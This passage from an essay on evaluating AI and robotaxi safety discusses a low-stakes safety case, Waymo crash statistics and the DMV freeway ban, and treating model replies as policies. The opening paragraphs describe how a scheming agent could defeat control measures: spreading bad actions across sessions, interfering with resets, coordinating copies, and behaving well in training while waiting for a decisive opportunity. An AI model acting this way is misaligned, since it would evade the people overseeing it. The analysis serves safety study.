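The sketch also depends on sessions being separate, since otherwise an agent could spread ten bad actions over ten sessions. Resetting the data centre helps separate them, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might interfere with the reset. Copies of the same model might also coordinate without communicating, because they would reason in the same way.

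In a high-stakes setting, the fourth claim is false by definition, because a few errors are enough to cause disaster. The third claim also fails, because retraining corrects an agent only after it has made a mistake and so can't protect against one that behaves well in training and waits for one decisive opportunity. Buhl and colleagues think the most dangerous superhuman systems will probably not be in low-stakes settings. They hope to extend the approach by checking proposed actions before the agent carries them out, but say that even the low-stakes argument is not yet strong with current techniques.

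### Waymo's average and its freeway incidents

The driverless taxi company Waymo has a very good average safety record, but regulators have restricted its service because of particular incidents. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that, in the company's analysis, its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. These comparisons count crashes regardless of fault.

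Independent researchers also found a large advantage. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the reductions as 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and only 35% in San Francisco.

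The data have gaps. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that the researchers had to discard about a quarter of the reported crashes because they were duplicates, happened off public roads or weren't really crashes. Waymo is also the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody can calculate similar rates for its competitors.

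On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Another had tried to get around Highway Patrol cars holding back traffic. A DMV spokesperson told KQED that the reason was "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" where there were workers and equipment (*'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*). Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures.

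Waymo replied that the recent incidents caused no injuries or collisions. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the company was working with the DMV to resume freeway service and had restricted its freeway operations elsewhere while evaluating its performance. As of 18 November, its cars were still carrying passengers on city streets. The DMV's restriction will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem.

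The company's average and the DMV's concern are compatible. Suppose human drivers would have caused 1,000 injury crashes over a given distance and Waymo's cars cause 180. If the cars also caused 20 injury crashes in construction zones, the total would be 200, still 80% below the human figure. The average over all driving would barely change, even though road workers might be in serious danger.

Under the two-part standard, safer driving elsewhere doesn't justify exposing those workers to an unnecessary risk. The absence of injuries isn't a full defence either, because a car that enters a work zone endangers people even if it misses them. The repeated incidents are stronger evidence against Waymo than any single one, since they suggest that the earlier corrections didn't work.

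The best argument for Waymo is that the restriction could also lead to deaths. If its cars are as much safer than human drivers on freeways as they are overall, and its passengers switch to cars with human drivers, there will be more injuries. A fair comparison would also need to include how often human drivers enter construction closures. But these arguments depend on the risks of freeway driving, which a good record on city streets can't establish. By restricting only freeways, the DMV addressed the hazard while keeping the benefits of driverless cars elsewhere.

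A deployment-wide average also combines different versions of the system. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's vehicles and software keep changing, which makes it hard to draw firm conclusions from miles driven by earlier versions. A recent update could make the cars safer or more dangerous than their average over 271 million miles. Evaluators should therefore report recent results separately, even though a shorter record contains fewer crashes and so gives a less precise estimate.

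Shared software also makes failures less independent than they are among human drivers. If one car misreads a type of road closure, others running the same software may make the same mistake, but a successful correction can improve the whole fleet.

### Treating a reply as a policy

The same is true of a language model that talks to millions of people. If many of them send the same message, the model will tend to answer them all similarly. A judge can therefore treat its way of answering as a policy and consider how that policy would affect everyone who might send the message.

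Developers already make choices of this kind when they decide how a model should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic intends its model Claude to behave, and the company uses the document in training. A single sentence in such a document can affect a very large number of conversations, so its writers have to consider many kinds of user at once.

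Suppose 100,000 people send a model the same question and ten of them intend to use the answer to hurt someone. A helpful answer is worth 1 unit to each of the other 99,990, and each of the ten will do H units of harm with it. Answering everyone is worth

99,990 − 10 × H.

Answering does 94,990 units of net good if H is 500, but about 9.9 million units of net harm if H is a million. The chance that any particular sender is malicious is 0.01% in both cases, so a rule that ignores risks below 1% would permit the model to answer both times. Considering all the senders together makes it obvious that answering is a mistake when H is a million.

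Someone who weighs the expected good and harm of each reply would already have avoided it. Dividing the formula by 100,000 gives the expected value of a single reply, which has the same sign. Treating replies as policies changes such a person's judgment only when the effects of one reply depend on how the model handles other messages.

If word spreads that the model answers a dangerous question, more people with bad intentions will ask it. With 1,000 malicious senders instead of ten, answering does more harm than good once H exceeds about 100, rather than 9,999. A refusal may also fail if people can try again. If a model refuses 99.99% of the time, someone who sends the same request 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting an answer.

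The right measure for a policy depends on how the harm arises. If every bad answer does similar, limited damage, the evaluator can weigh the total damage against the benefits to everyone else. But if a single answer would let someone cause a catastrophe, the evaluator needs to know the chance that the model never gives that answer, whoever asks and however often.

Refusing everyone is also a policy, and it would leave the 99,990 honest users in the example without help. The model may be able to do better by leaving out the detail that makes the answer dangerous. If the remaining answer still gives each honest user 0.8 units of good, and the other ten can't use it to do harm, the model will do about 80,000 units of good.
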